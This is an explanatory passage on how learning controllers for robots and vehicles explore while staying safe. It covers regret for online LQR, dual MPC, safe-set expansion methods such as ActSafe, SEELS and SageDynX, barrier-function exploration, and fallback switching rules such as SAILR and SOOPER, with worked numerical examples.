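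Leaving out the noise altogether is risky. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (Bartos, Lee et al., 2026) points out that a purely certainty-equivalent controller can get stuck with estimates that no longer improve. It then loses a fixed amount at every step, so regret grows in proportion to T.

The constants matter on a real machine. If the two losses are C/s and D·T·s, the best variance is s = √(C/(D·T)), so if modelling errors reduce performance 100 times as much, the machine needs ten times the noise variance. But C and D depend on the dynamics that the controller is trying to learn, and the theoretical bounds are of little help in estimating them. For example, one bound from Mania and colleagues contains the ninth power of a quantity that measures the size of the system's matrices. It establishes how regret grows with T, but an engineer could not use it to set s.

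### When errors cost more

The √T rate depends on the loss growing with the square of the error. Earlier work by Dean and colleagues used a robust controller, designed to work for every model within a margin of error, and could guarantee only a loss proportional to the error itself. The loss per step is then about 1/√(sT), and the total becomes

regret ≈ √(T/s) + Ts

The best variance s now shrinks only as T^(−1/3), and regret grows as T^(2/3). For T = 10,000, the best s is about 0.03 and the regret is about 880, compared with 200 in the quadratic case.

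Some machines have a loss of this kind. The car's best braking request is right at the limit of grip. If the controller slightly underestimates that limit, the stopping distance grows roughly in proportion to the error, because the optimum lies at an edge where the loss curve is not flat.

For LQR, whether a robust controller or a certainty-equivalent one performs better depends on how accurate the model already is. Certainty equivalence has the smaller loss once the model errors are small, but they must be much smaller before theory can guarantee that it keeps the system stable. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate, and note that Dean and colleagues' experiments showed the same pattern. It therefore makes sense to start with a robust controller and switch to certainty equivalence as the model improves.

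### Can a cleverer method do better?

Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that regret cannot, in general, be reduced to the order of log T, which is about 9 for T = 10,000. Some researchers had conjectured that this was possible with a less crude way of exploring than adding random noise.

Their proof uses the same ambiguity that made two balancing robots indistinguishable in routine data. When the machine runs the best controller for one model, some nearby models fit its data equally well, and those models have different best controllers.

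A rough version of the argument holds for any exploration method. Suppose the total regret over T steps is R. Regret is the sum of squared departures from the best commands, and these departures also provide the information about the hidden differences, so the amount of information the controller collects is also about R. The squared error in its gain is then at least about 1/R, which adds about T/R to the regret over T steps. R must therefore be at least T/R, which means it is at least √T.

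The lowest achievable regret also depends on the size of the machine. With p command inputs and n state variables, it is of order √(p²nT), apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the regret, while doubling the number of state variables raises it by about 41%. Certainty equivalence with random noise achieves this rate, which no method can beat in the worst case among a group of similar machines. The bound ignores constant factors, though, and a method that directs its exploration better may still have lower regret on a particular machine.

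Bartos and colleagues propose a method that adds no random noise. They use the matrix Σφφᵀ from the previous section to find the directions with little data, and temporarily lower the cost of states and commands in those directions. This changes the controller's gain, and the new gain supplies the missing information. The method also has regret of order √T. In simulations of an aircraft's pitch and of a drone, each with 40 random noise sequences and 200 steps, it had the lowest median regret of five methods, although the results were close. The theoretical size of the cost reduction depends on quantities that are unknown in practice, so the team tuned it by cross-validation.

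### When routine data are enough

Prior knowledge can reduce the need to explore. If someone has measured the motor strength b on a test bench, the balancing robot's routine data are enough to determine a. After t steps, the squared error in a is about 1/t, and so is the loss at that step. The total loss over 10,000 steps is then about 10 (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10,000), compared with 200 when both a and b are unknown.

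Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, works out when such low regret is possible. Some changes to the model can't be detected while the best controller is running. If none of these changes alters the best gain, at least to a first approximation, the controller can achieve regret of order log T. If any of them does, regret is of order √T.

An example based on Liu's has a = 0.6, b = 1 and a cost per step of 0.82x² + u². The best gain is 0.3, which multiplies the state by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 at each step. A machine with a = 0.66 and b = 1.2 behaves identically under this gain, because 0.66 − 1.2 × 0.3 is also 0.3. But the best gain for that machine is about 0.32, so the controller has to explore to distinguish the two machines.

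Now suppose a and b are known, but the command also disturbs a second state variable by an unknown multiple of u + 0.3x. The best controller, u = −0.3x, keeps this disturbance at zero, so the data contain no information about the multiple. Learning the multiple would bring no benefit, because the best gain is 0.3 whatever the multiple is.

Liu's main theorem applies to machines close to a known reference model, and the range of machines it covers shrinks as the run gets longer. Still, before adding noise to the commands, engineers can check which unknowns affect the best controller and whether they can measure any of them separately.

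### What the rule assumes

The 1/√T rule for the noise variance comes from a simplified model that omits much of what makes hardware difficult. The model assumes linear dynamics, so better estimates of a and b eventually make every prediction accurate. If a robot's motor responds differently at high speed, a linear model will have some error no matter how much data it is fitted to. The dynamics must also stay constant, because a controller whose added noise fades away cannot track the changes caused by wear.

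The usual analysis assumes a controller that already stabilises the machine and a model close enough to the truth for the loss to be quadratic. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) removes the need for an initial stabilising controller by using an adaptive method that first brings the machine under control, and it still achieves √T regret. However, a real robot may fall before the method stabilises it.

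The basic problem also has no limits on the state. Its cost function penalizes a large tilt but does not forbid it, and normally distributed noise occasionally produces a very large command. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) achieves the √T rate while meeting probabilistic constraints at every step, so limits do not necessarily worsen the rate, but its controller needs more than added noise.

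### Information terms in predictive control

Many machines with nonlinear dynamics and limits use model predictive control, or MPC. At each step, the controller uses its model to plan several commands ahead, applies the first one and then plans again. Ordinary MPC plans as if the model will never improve, so it sees no benefit in a command that would improve it. Dual MPC adds that benefit to the planning cost:

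planning cost = tracking error + control effort − α × information

The weight α sets how much performance the controller will give up for information. The information term can be, for example, the expected reduction in parameter variance or a measure of excitation.

Mulagaleti and Bemporad (2026), in *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems*, begin with a cost of this form but replace it with a two-stage method, which is faster to compute and remains stable when the model changes. Instead of setting α, the user chooses the share β of the command range to reserve for exploration. If commands range from −1 to 1 and β is 0.3, the tracking command must stay between −0.7 and 0.7, and exploration can add or subtract up to 0.3.

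The first stage plans the tracking command so that the model's predicted states stay within a specified region whatever exploration adds. The second stage draws 20 random sequences of small perturbations and selects the one that gives the most excitation. It measures excitation by the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from recent and planned commands, much like the test in the previous section. The controller applies the sum of the two commands, measures the result and updates the model. It accepts an update only if the next planning problem still has a solution.

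Mulagaleti and Bemporad tested the method in a simulation of two masses joined by nonlinear springs and dampers. The controller pushed the first mass to make the second follow a target that jumped between positions. The controller began with a 42-parameter model fitted to only 100 measurements. The model's mean squared error was 0.003 on those measurements but 0.198 on a separate set of 10,000. They then ran each setting for 5,000 steps, or 100 simulated seconds, on ten random targets.

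| Setting | Tracking cost | Limit violations | Final model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 390 ± 59 | 0.15 ± 0.21 | 0.198 |
| Learning, β = 0 | 350 ± 76 | 1.16 ± 1.38 | 0.045 |
| Learning, β = 0.1 | 308 ± 60 | 3.67 ± 3.62 | 0.009 |
| Learning, β = 0.2 | 244 ± 38 | 0.93 ± 1.00 | 0.007 |
| Learning, β = 0.3 | 204 ± 27 | 0.18 ± 0.23 | 0.006 |

Exploring with β = 0.3 reduced the tracking cost by 42% compared with learning from ordinary commands alone. Most of the improvement in the final model came from raising β from 0 to 0.1, but the tracking cost kept falling at higher β because larger perturbations improved the model sooner, so more of the run benefited.

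Violations, however, were worst at β = 0.1, where exploration pushed the mass past its limits before the model had become accurate. The method's guarantees apply to the model's predictions, not to the real system, so the low violation figure at β = 0.3 is only an observation from this simulation.

Above 0.3, performance got worse because the tracking command no longer had enough force to follow the target. Mulagaleti and Bemporad had also chosen the initial model so that the planning problem had a solution at β = 0.3, which may partly explain why the limit appeared there. The best setting probably also depends on the length of the run, because the perturbations continue to reduce performance after the model has become accurate. The term Ts in the LQR formula represents this continuing loss in performance. A controller that ran for days would probably do better with a β that shrank over time.

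The same difficulty arises whenever the user chooses the weight. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) notes that too large a weight worsens performance on the main task, while too small a weight suppresses exploration. Tracking error and information also have different units, so a weight that works on one machine may be badly wrong on another.

In some problems, the weight follows from the cost itself. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Optimization with Active Learning in Uncertain Environment*, consider a machine that has to find and hold an unknown best operating point r, as an anti-lock brake does when it looks for the wheel slip that gives the most grip. If the controller's estimate of r has mean m and variance P, the expected squared distance from a position x to r is

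(x − m)² + P

The first term is smallest at the best estimate, and the second shrinks when a plan's measurements reduce the variance. Suppose the brake's best estimate is a slip of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Staying there has an expected cost of 0.04² = 0.0016 per step if the measurements don't reduce the variance. Moving to 0.12 adds 0.02² = 0.0004, but if the measurements there halve the variance to 0.0008, later steps at that position have an expected cost of only 0.0012. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) divides the cost in the same way and estimates the mean and variance with an ensemble of models.

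Tan and colleagues assume that the machine's dynamics are known and only the operating point is uncertain, so their method does not learn a dynamics model. They add small random signals to the end of each plan to guarantee enough excitation. The user still influences how much the controller explores by choosing the planning horizon, because the cost function includes the benefit of lower variance only over the planned steps. A controller that plans ten steps ahead therefore tends to explore less than one that plans a hundred, even if both will run all day.

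## How can a machine try new behaviour and stay provably safe?

In Mulagaleti and Bemporad's simulation of two masses joined by springs, a little exploration led to more limit violations than no exploration, because the controller relied on a model that was still inaccurate. To guarantee that the real machine stays safe, a controller has to check each plan against every model that could still be true. It can then choose the most informative plan that passes.

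### The basic loop

Suppose the small remote-controlled car drives towards a wall, on a floor whose friction coefficient μ is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9. Slipping does no harm this time, but the car must not touch the wall. Its safe set consists of the combinations of speed and distance from which it can stop in time under every plausible model. Leaving noise aside, the method repeats five steps:

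1. Keep a set of plausible models. At the start it contains every μ from 0.3 to 0.9.
2. Find the plans that meet the constraint under all of these models and end in the safe set. With μ = 0.3, a full stop from 3 m/s takes about 1.5 metres, so a hard stop that begins two metres from the wall passes.
3. Choose the most informative of these plans. A gentle stop would also pass but reveal nothing about μ, so the car brakes hard.
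4. Carry out the plan and update the set of models. After 25 time steps of hard braking, spread over a few stops, μ lies between 0.48 and 0.52.
5. Recompute the safe set. Two metres from the wall, the highest safe speed was 3.4 m/s. It is now 4.3 m/s.

Plans have to end in the safe set because each one covers only a limited time. Without this rule, a plan could meet the constraint for a second and still leave the car travelling at top speed a centimetre from the wall.

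When the unknown is a whole function, most of these methods use a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction for every state and action, together with a standard deviation σ that is small near the data and larger elsewhere. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, count a function f as plausible if, for every state x and action u,

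|f(x, u) − prediction(x, u)| ≤ β · σ(x, u)

The plausible values are therefore the prediction plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty. The multiple is

β = B + √(G + 2 ln(n/δ))

where n is the number of state variables, δ is the allowed probability that the bounds fail, and G measures the information in the data, starting from zero. B limits how complicated the true dynamics can be, and engineers have to supply it in advance.

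With B = 1, four state variables and δ = 0.05, β is about 4 before any data arrive, compared with about 2 for an ordinary 95% interval. It is larger because the bounds must hold for all states, actions and rounds at once. The guarantees that follow apply to a real machine only if such bounds are valid for it.

### How the safe set grows

The wall example is easy because an informative plan is safe from the start. If slipping counts as a safety violation, the car is again limited to gentle requests of at most 2.9 m/s², and the loop ends before the model has learned anything.

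Now suppose the constraint tolerates a little slip, so that braking may fall up to 0.3 m/s² short of the request. The car can request 3.2 m/s², because the shortfall is within the limit even if μ is 0.3. If it gets the full 3.2, μ must be at least 0.33, so it can safely request 3.5 next. With exact measurements and a true μ of 0.5, the seventh request, at about 5.0 m/s², falls slightly short and shows that the maximum deceleration is 4.9. With noise, if each round determines the deceleration only to within 0.2 m/s², the request can rise by about 0.1 per round instead of 0.3.

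Smoothness has the same effect in more general problems. If similar actions have similar results, data from the edge of the safe set also reduce the uncertainty just outside it.

Yanan Sui and colleagues used this idea in SafeOpt, a 2015 method for optimizing an unknown function without trying unsafe inputs. On a machine, the inputs can be a few controller settings. The method starts from settings known to be safe, uses a Gaussian process to find others that are safe even under pessimistic assumptions, and tests uncertain ones among these to extend the safe range. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) reports that descendants of SafeOpt have learned quickly and safely on real machines but are hard to scale beyond a few settings.

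SafeOpt needs no dynamics model, but in 2017 Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues applied safe-set expansion to learned dynamics. They defined safety by a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must keep falling as the machine settles. According to As and colleagues, Berkenkamp's method assumes a simulator that can generate data on request, so it does not suit a machine that has to learn as it runs.

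ActSafe, As and colleagues' own method, learns a dynamics model from episodes that all begin in the same state. It uses the expected-cost meaning of safety, with a budget d for the average cost per episode. For each policy π′ in the safe set, let P(π′) be its highest expected cost under any plausible model. A new policy π joins the set if

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where D is an upper limit on how much the costs of the two policies can differ. Suppose the budget is 25 and P(π′) is 20. Policies within a distance of 5 then join the set. If more data bring P(π′) down to 12, the permitted distance rises to 13. The set grows because the controller becomes less pessimistic about policies it already considers safe.

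During this expansion phase, ActSafe ignores the reward and runs the safe policy whose predicted path has the most model uncertainty. The best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and a method that only maximizes reward may never collect the data needed to include it. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximizing the reward.

In the ActSafe paper, As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm runs has an average cost within the budget. After enough episodes, its policy comes within a chosen margin of the best one reachable in a given number of expansions of the safe set. The bound on the number of episodes contains the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. The bound guarantees that learning finishes, but it is too loose for planning an experiment.

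The distance D is also very conservative. If episodes last 100 steps and the cost is at most 1 per step, a new policy whose actions change the next state by a thousandth of the noise's standard deviation at every step can add 10 to D through that change alone. As and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion rule is generally difficult to evaluate when states and actions are continuous, and they value it mainly for the insight it gives.

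In simulated experiments with a Gaussian process, ActSafe explored safely and efficiently. A practical version uses neural networks and can learn from camera images. On standard benchmarks, it had significantly fewer constraint violations than competing methods, though not necessarily zero. The theorem would cover the networks only if their uncertainty estimates were well calibrated.

### Exploring and coming back

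Lew and colleagues designed their method, SEELS, for machines that start with no provably safe way to do their job, such as the space robot with a payload of unknown mass. With SEELS, the machine explores until it finds a safe plan for the task, then carries out that plan.

Before deployment, the team uses meta-learning to train a neural network on data from many related systems. Here it produces a model instead of a policy. The network converts each state and action into a list of numbers φ, called features. For each state variable, the model predicts the unknown part of the dynamics as

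θ · φ(state, action)

On the new system, the network stays fixed and only the weights θ change. Finding them is much like finding a and b for the balancing robot, except that the space robot has 32 weights for each of its six state variables. Because the model is linear in these weights, Lew and colleagues can calculate a set that contains the true weights throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ.

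To check a plan, SEELS draws up to 2,500 combinations of plausible weights and noise and simulates the plan under each one. At every step, it encloses the simulated states in the smallest possible convex shape. Each shape approximates the reachable set, which is all the states the robot could be in at that step.

SEELS first looks for a plan whose reachable sets satisfy every constraint and finish inside the goal region. If there is none, it looks for an informative plan whose reachable sets finish inside the initial safe set, where a simple controller can hold the robot indefinitely. The robot follows this plan, updates its weights and tries again to plan a route to the goal.

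The score of an exploratory plan includes, for each step and state variable, the information term

½ ln(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

Here Λ is the matrix Σφφᵀ of past data, plus a term for prior knowledge. Suppose φ is the single number 2. The measurement then scores 0.35 if Λ is 4, but only 0.02 if Λ is 100. The robot therefore tends to choose movements unlike those it has already made.

The plausible set of weights is valid for the whole run, so the robot meets all its constraints with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the task takes. An exploratory plan always exists because the robot can run the holding controller for one more step. But the theorem guarantees arrival at the goal only if a provably safe route eventually appears, and Lew and colleagues do not prove that exploration will produce one.

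In a simulated test, SEELS controlled a three-joint arm with unknown masses. Both a light and a heavy arm explored first, then reached the goal without violating a constraint. A controller that ignored the uncertainty about the masses went straight for the goal, failed to reach it and violated constraints.

A larger test used 250 random versions of the space robot problem, with total masses between 25 and 60 kg and four arrangements of obstacles. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal and met every constraint. These are the results at the higher of two noise levels:

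| Method | Allowed failure probability δ | Exploratory excursions (average) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEELS | 0.1 | 2.4 | 90.0% |
| SEELS | 0.2 | 2.3 | 89.6% |
| SEELS | 0.5 | 2.0 | 82.8% |
| Same procedure with generic features | 0.1 | 1.0 | 54.4% |
| Best estimate only, no exploration | – | 0 | 37.2% |

With δ = 0.1 the success rate was exactly the 90% the theorem requires, though the margin of error was nearly four percentage points. With δ = 0.5 it was far above the required 50%, so the method was more cautious than necessary. Accepting more risk reduced the number of excursions by less than 0.5 on average.

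With the generic features, which came from a standard random formula instead of meta-learning, the robot succeeded in only 54% of runs, although δ was still 0.1. Lew and colleagues attribute this to the features being unable to represent the true dynamics, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. The safety guarantee therefore depends on training data from systems similar to the new one. At the lower noise level, SEELS succeeded in about 93% of runs whatever the value of δ. The team suspects that most of the remaining failures occurred because the reachable sets were built from a limited number of samples and were too small.

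Lew and colleagues also ran SEELS with δ = 0.1 on a physical version of the robot, which weighs about 16 kg and glides on a table, pushed by eight small gas thrusters. The table was slightly tilted and had some friction, the thrusters were imperfect, and the robot became lighter as it used gas. They report that the method was reliable and fast enough to run in real time.

### Learning from a plan that misses its target

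SEELS must return to its initial safe set after every excursion, and it does not guarantee that exploring will reduce the uncertainty enough. Prajapat and colleagues address both problems in a paper that also appeared as *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*.

A robot with an inaccurate model cannot reliably reach the states where measurements would be most useful. One solution is to be optimistic about reaching those states but pessimistic about safety. A plan only has to reach an informative state under at least one plausible model, but it must meet every constraint and return to the safe set under all of them.

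Suppose a drone's model is uncertain about the airflow near a ledge. Under one plausible model, a certain plan takes the drone to the ledge. Under the others, the air pushes it elsewhere, but always clear of obstacles. If the drone reaches the ledge, it measures the airflow there. If it ends up far from where the plan predicted, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and measurements from that part of the flight improve the model.

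To make this precise, suppose the model's error is at most e at every step. After h steps, the planned and actual positions can then differ by at most

(e + w) · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

where w is the largest possible noise and L limits how much a small difference can grow in one step. With e = 1 cm, no noise and L = 1.1, the limit is 16 cm after ten steps. A drone that finishes 20 cm from its planned position must have passed through a state where the model's error was more than 1 cm. After 50 steps the same limit is more than 11 metres, so the argument becomes very weak for long plans.

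The theorem assumes that the noise is bounded and the dynamics are smooth, with a known limit B on their complexity. New measurements must provide diminishing information, as with common Gaussian processes. A known controller must keep the machine inside the starting safe set under every plausible model, and the machine must be able to move between any two states in that set within a fixed time.

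With probability at least 1 − δ, the machine then never violates a constraint, and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. At that point, the controller can prove that a policy is safe if it is safe on the true machine by a margin ε and connected to the initial safe policies through other safe ones. Halving the tolerance for model error multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by at least four.

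Learning everything that is safe to learn may take much longer than the task requires. The paper's second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore compares the best reward possible under any plausible model with the best reward it can already guarantee, and stops exploring once the two are close. It always keeps a safe route back to the safe set, but it replans whenever it has useful new data, without returning there first.

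A further theorem shows that SageDynX finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time, but it covers only rewards over a fixed planning horizon and requires the model to be accurate inside the safe set from the start. For one common type of Gaussian process, Prajapat and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a similar result with far fewer measurements in the worst case. The upper and lower bounds on the number of measurements differ only in the power of a logarithm, though that power grows with the number of state variables.

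In simulation, SageDynX controlled a racing car that had to stay on its track and a drone that followed a heart-shaped path through aerodynamic disturbances. Over ten random seeds per test, it had roughly a tenth of the regret of each of two alternatives. One never updated its model, and the other explored for a fixed period before starting the task, 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car. Much of SageDynX's advantage over the fixed period probably came from exploring only where the task required it. Computing a sequence of commands for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real-time use.

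### The cost of a strict safety threshold

A stricter safety requirement rules out more experiments. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) examines how much this slows learning when the noise is also unknown. In this method, a control is a short list of settings that determines the commands for a whole run. The method learns the probability distribution of the machine's state at each moment under a given control.

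At every moment of the run, the machine must be outside the unsafe region with probability at least 1 − ε. This is weaker than requiring the same probability of staying outside it for the whole run. The machine must also finish, with high enough probability, in a region from which it can return to its starting conditions. The method estimates both probabilities, subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each, and tests the most uncertain control that still meets the requirements.

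In the simulation, a vehicle moved around a square 20 units wide, with strong random disturbances in one part of it. It drove in two chosen directions for a few seconds each, and a feedback controller then steered it back towards the centre. The square was the safe region, and each run had to end within 2.5 units of the centre. Brogat-Motte and colleagues tried 1,000 controls at each of four thresholds, using the same threshold for leaving the square and for failing to return. They then tested how well the model predicted the two probabilities across 1,000 controls:

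| Allowed probability of failure | Mean squared error, staying in the square | Mean squared error, returning to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.701 | 0.692 |
| 0.3 | 0.522 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.374 | 0.370 |
| No limit | 0.0023 | 0.0024 |

Looser thresholds led to faster information gain, but even a 50% threshold left an error about 160 times as large as exploration with no limit did.

An error of 0.7 is very large for a probability, but the strict model's predictions closely matched the true movements for three controls known to be safe. Far from its data, the model's estimate of safety falls towards zero, so most of the error probably came from safe controls that the strict search had not yet reached. Brogat-Motte and colleagues observe that controls close to the threshold slow exploration and may stop it altogether, because the model has to be very accurate there before exploration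 can continue.

The method would be slow on hardware because it has to repeat each control many times to estimate the probabilities. In one case covered by the theorem, the required number of repeats per control grows with the cube of the number of controls, so doubling the number of controls means repeating each one eight times as often.

### Starting without a safe controller

All these methods begin with a policy or controller that is already safe. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. Its controller can start with a model that predicts no movement, whatever the command.

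It does need a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For a car following another vehicle, Capone and colleagues use

h = gap − 1.8 × speed

so a car at 24 m/s has to stay at least 43 metres behind. A safe command must not let h fall too fast as it approaches zero. The engineers have to know the function in advance, and at every state there must be some command that meets this condition with a margin to spare.

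The learned model gives a lower and an upper bound on how fast h will change under each command. If any commands are safe even at the lower bound, the controller uses the one closest to what the driver or main controller requested. If none are, it applies the command with the highest upper bound, which could turn out to be the safest, for a very short time, then measures the result and updates the model. Capone and colleagues call this bandit exploration, after the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

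Each failed attempt brings the machine a little closer to the edge of the safe region. The proof shows that a limited number of measurements is enough to find a safe command, so the machine stays safe with high probability if it can take them all before it reaches the edge. Suppose h has a margin of 1, can fall by at most 10 per second, and the controller may need 1,000 measurements. The controller then has 0.1 seconds to take them, or 0.0001 seconds each.

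In the main simulations, Capone and colleagues took a measurement every 0.00001 seconds. The trailing car explored often at the start, had learned enough after about six seconds, and stayed safe throughout the 100-second run. A simulated quadrotor drone needed about two seconds before it could hover safely. In another test with 100 different starting conditions, failures appeared when measurements were less frequent, but choosing exploratory commands at random caused more.

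These conditions are far from those on most hardware. The simulated controller took 100,000 measurements per second, while the walking robot ANYmal D recorded about 50 transitions per second in Li and colleagues' experiment. The method also needs measurements of how fast the state changes. If acceleration were calculated from two speed readings 0.00001 seconds apart, each with an error of 0.05 m/s, the error would be about 7,000 m/s², so a real car would need a separate acceleration sensor. The quadrotor's thrust limit was 15,000 m/s², about 1,500 times the acceleration of gravity, so it could recover from mistakes that a real drone could not.

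### What stays out of reach

The methods have different starting requirements, and each leaves some behaviour unexplored:

| Method | What it needs at the start | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | A policy with an average cost within the budget, and a reset after every episode | Policies it cannot connect to the initial ones by small, provably safe changes |
| SEELS | A controller that holds the machine in a starting region, and training data from similar systems | Goals that remain too uncertain after every safe excursion from that region |
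| Prajapat and colleagues | A safe set the machine can move around in, bounded noise and a limit on the complexity of the dynamics | Safe policies cut off by unsafe ones, or too close to a constraint |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | One safe control and a reliable way to reset | Safe controls beyond a bottleneck it cannot pass |
| Capone and colleagues | A barrier function with a margin, and very fast measurements | Improvements in performance, because it explores only when it has no provably safe command |

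Some of these limits would remain even with unlimited time. Suppose a motor runs safely below 1,000 or above 2,000 revolutions per minute but vibrates until it breaks at speeds in between. A method that starts in the slower range and moves in small steps between safe speeds will never reach the faster one. Prajapat and colleagues note that the set of safe policies generally has separate parts like these, so their theorem covers only the part connected to the starting policies.

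The margin ε excludes other policies. It has to be at least proportional to the largest possible noise, so a line along the very edge of the track may never be provably safe for a racing car, even if that line is the fastest.

The starting requirements can also be hard to meet. Lew and colleagues trained their simulated arm's model on links weighing 1.75 to 2.25 kg, and the light arm in their test had 1.85 kg links. Any lighter arm would have left its starting region within a second, before it could learn anything. An engineer who cannot find a region that is safe under every plausible model has to narrow the range of models first or use another protection, such as SOOPER's cautious backup policy during exploration.

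## What changes when a known-safe policy stands by as a fallback?

The methods in the previous section check a whole plan against every plausible model before the machine carries it out. A controller with the known-safe policy as a fallback only needs to check that the fallback could still take over safely after the next action. If the learning policy later selects a dangerous action, the controller can override it.

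Suppose the small car approaches a wall at 3 m/s. Its fallback is the cautious policy from the first section, which brakes at 2 m/s² and stops in 2.25 metres. The car covers 0.3 metres in a 0.1-second time step, so while it is more than 2.55 metres away, it can try any action in the next step that does not increase its speed, and at 2.55 metres the fallback takes over. For example, the car can brake until the wheels slip and measure the grip, without predicting how a complete hard stop would go.

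The model still has to predict the effect of one unfamiliar action and how the fallback would perform afterwards. Engineers often have plenty of data from the known-safe policy, which helps predict the fallback's performance. But exploration can bring the machine into states where nobody has run that policy.

### Fallback policies and safety filters

Like a fallback, a safety filter overrides the learning policy, but it changes only one action at a time. It replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and the learning policy chooses again at the next step. If a car's learning policy commands full throttle near a wall, a filter might cut the throttle to a third, while a fallback would brake the car to a stop.

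A filter interferes less than a fallback policy, so the machine can work closer to its limits. But the filter has to identify the safe actions in every state, which includes checking that a safe action will still exist several steps later. A fallback policy supplies those later actions. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a fallback that acts for many steps, until a legged robot is close to standing upright again. It treats a filter as the special case in which the fallback acts for a single step.

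### Deciding when to take over

The simplest rule is to switch to the fallback whenever the estimated risk of an action exceeds a fixed threshold. *SEVI* (2026), a method for learning on physical robots, uses one threshold for risk and another for uncertainty about that risk. The learning policy regains control once the risk and uncertainty of its proposed actions are both within their thresholds.

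A fixed threshold works badly in states where the fallback is dangerous too. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and the car is on a slippery patch where the fallback crashes 30% of the time. An action with a 20% chance of a crash exceeds the threshold, so the rule hands control to the worse option. SAILR, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compares the two risks instead. The fallback takes over only if

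risk of the proposed action − risk of the fallback's action > η

Each risk is the estimated chance of eventual failure if the fallback chooses every later action, and η is a small tolerance. On the slippery patch the difference is negative, so the learning policy keeps control. The fallback therefore has to be safe from the machine's starting state but not from every state it might reach.

The tolerance can add up over a run. SAILR weights an event t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 per step can raise the total probability of failure by as much as 0.1.

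During training, SAILR treats each takeover by the fallback policy as the end of the run and gives the learning policy a penalty of 1. The best policy under these rules never triggers a takeover, so the machine can eventually operate without the fallback. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training runs than standard methods.

### SOOPER's switching test

SOOPER, short for Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL, uses expected-cost safety with a budget d. Wendl and colleagues let the learning policy take its proposed action at step t only if

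cost so far + γᵗ · Q(state, action) < d

Here Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the machine takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback. Finding the worst plausible model would take too much computation, so SOOPER predicts the path with its best model and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

Q = expected discounted sum of (cost + λ · model uncertainty)

If λ is large enough, Q is at least as high as the expected cost under any plausible model.

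Suppose a car pays a cost of 0.5 for each time step with half its body over a marked line and 1 for each step with its whole body over it. The budget is 5 and γ is 0.9. One run might go as follows:

| Step | Cost so far | Discount | Q for the proposed action | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 | Learning policy |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.20 | Learning policy |
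| 3 | 1.40 | 0.81 | 4.0 | 4.64 | Learning policy |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.729 | 4.5 | 5.49 | Fallback |

The car uses 0.5 units of the budget in the first step and 1 in each of the next two. At step 4 the total would exceed 5, so the fallback takes over. The expected total then stays at or below 4.64, because the test at step 3 already included the fallback's use of the budget from step 4 onwards. The safety proof repeats this argument for every step. An accepted action leaves enough of the budget for the fallback, and the fallback uses no more than the test included.

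The fallback may have taken over unnecessarily. Suppose the 4.5 at step 4 is 2.5 in predicted cost plus a 2.0 penalty for uncertainty. Without the penalty, the total would be about 4.0. If more data halve the penalty, the total falls to 4.8, and the same action passes the test in a later episode.

The proof requires a very large λ. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, costs of at most 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a confidence multiple β of 4, the formula gives about 24,000. A model uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add 24 to the cost of every step. An engineer can choose a smaller λ by trial, but then the proof no longer applies. When Wendl and colleagues varied λ on a simulated task, higher values kept the cost within budget more reliably but earned less reward.

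### Training in a model that ends at the fallback

SOOPER trains the learning policy inside its learned dynamics model, where unsafe actions do no damage. A simulated run ends as soon as the switching test would call the fallback. The learning policy then receives a final reward equal to the fallback's lowest expected total reward from that state under any plausible model.

Suppose the fallback would earn at least 20 from some state. A safe route worth 30 is better than letting the fallback take over, so the learning policy gains by finding it. But if the only safe alternative is a detour worth 15, the takeover is better. With SAILR's fixed penalty, the learning policy would choose the detour.

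Wendl and colleagues also trained a version without these endings on two tasks, a race car and a cart balancing a pole. The machine needed the fallback less often as training went on when the endings were included. Without them, costs remained high because the learning policy received no signal that its actions were triggering takeovers.

Each real episode contains actions from two controllers, the learning policy and the fallback. The dynamics model can learn from both without bias, because the next state depends on the action and not on which controller chose it. Methods that improve a policy directly from its own runs do become biased, because they attribute the fallback's actions to the learning policy. Daneshmand and colleagues correct this by leaving the fallback's actions out of the policy update while still counting the rewards that followed them.

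### Exploring and enlarging the safe set

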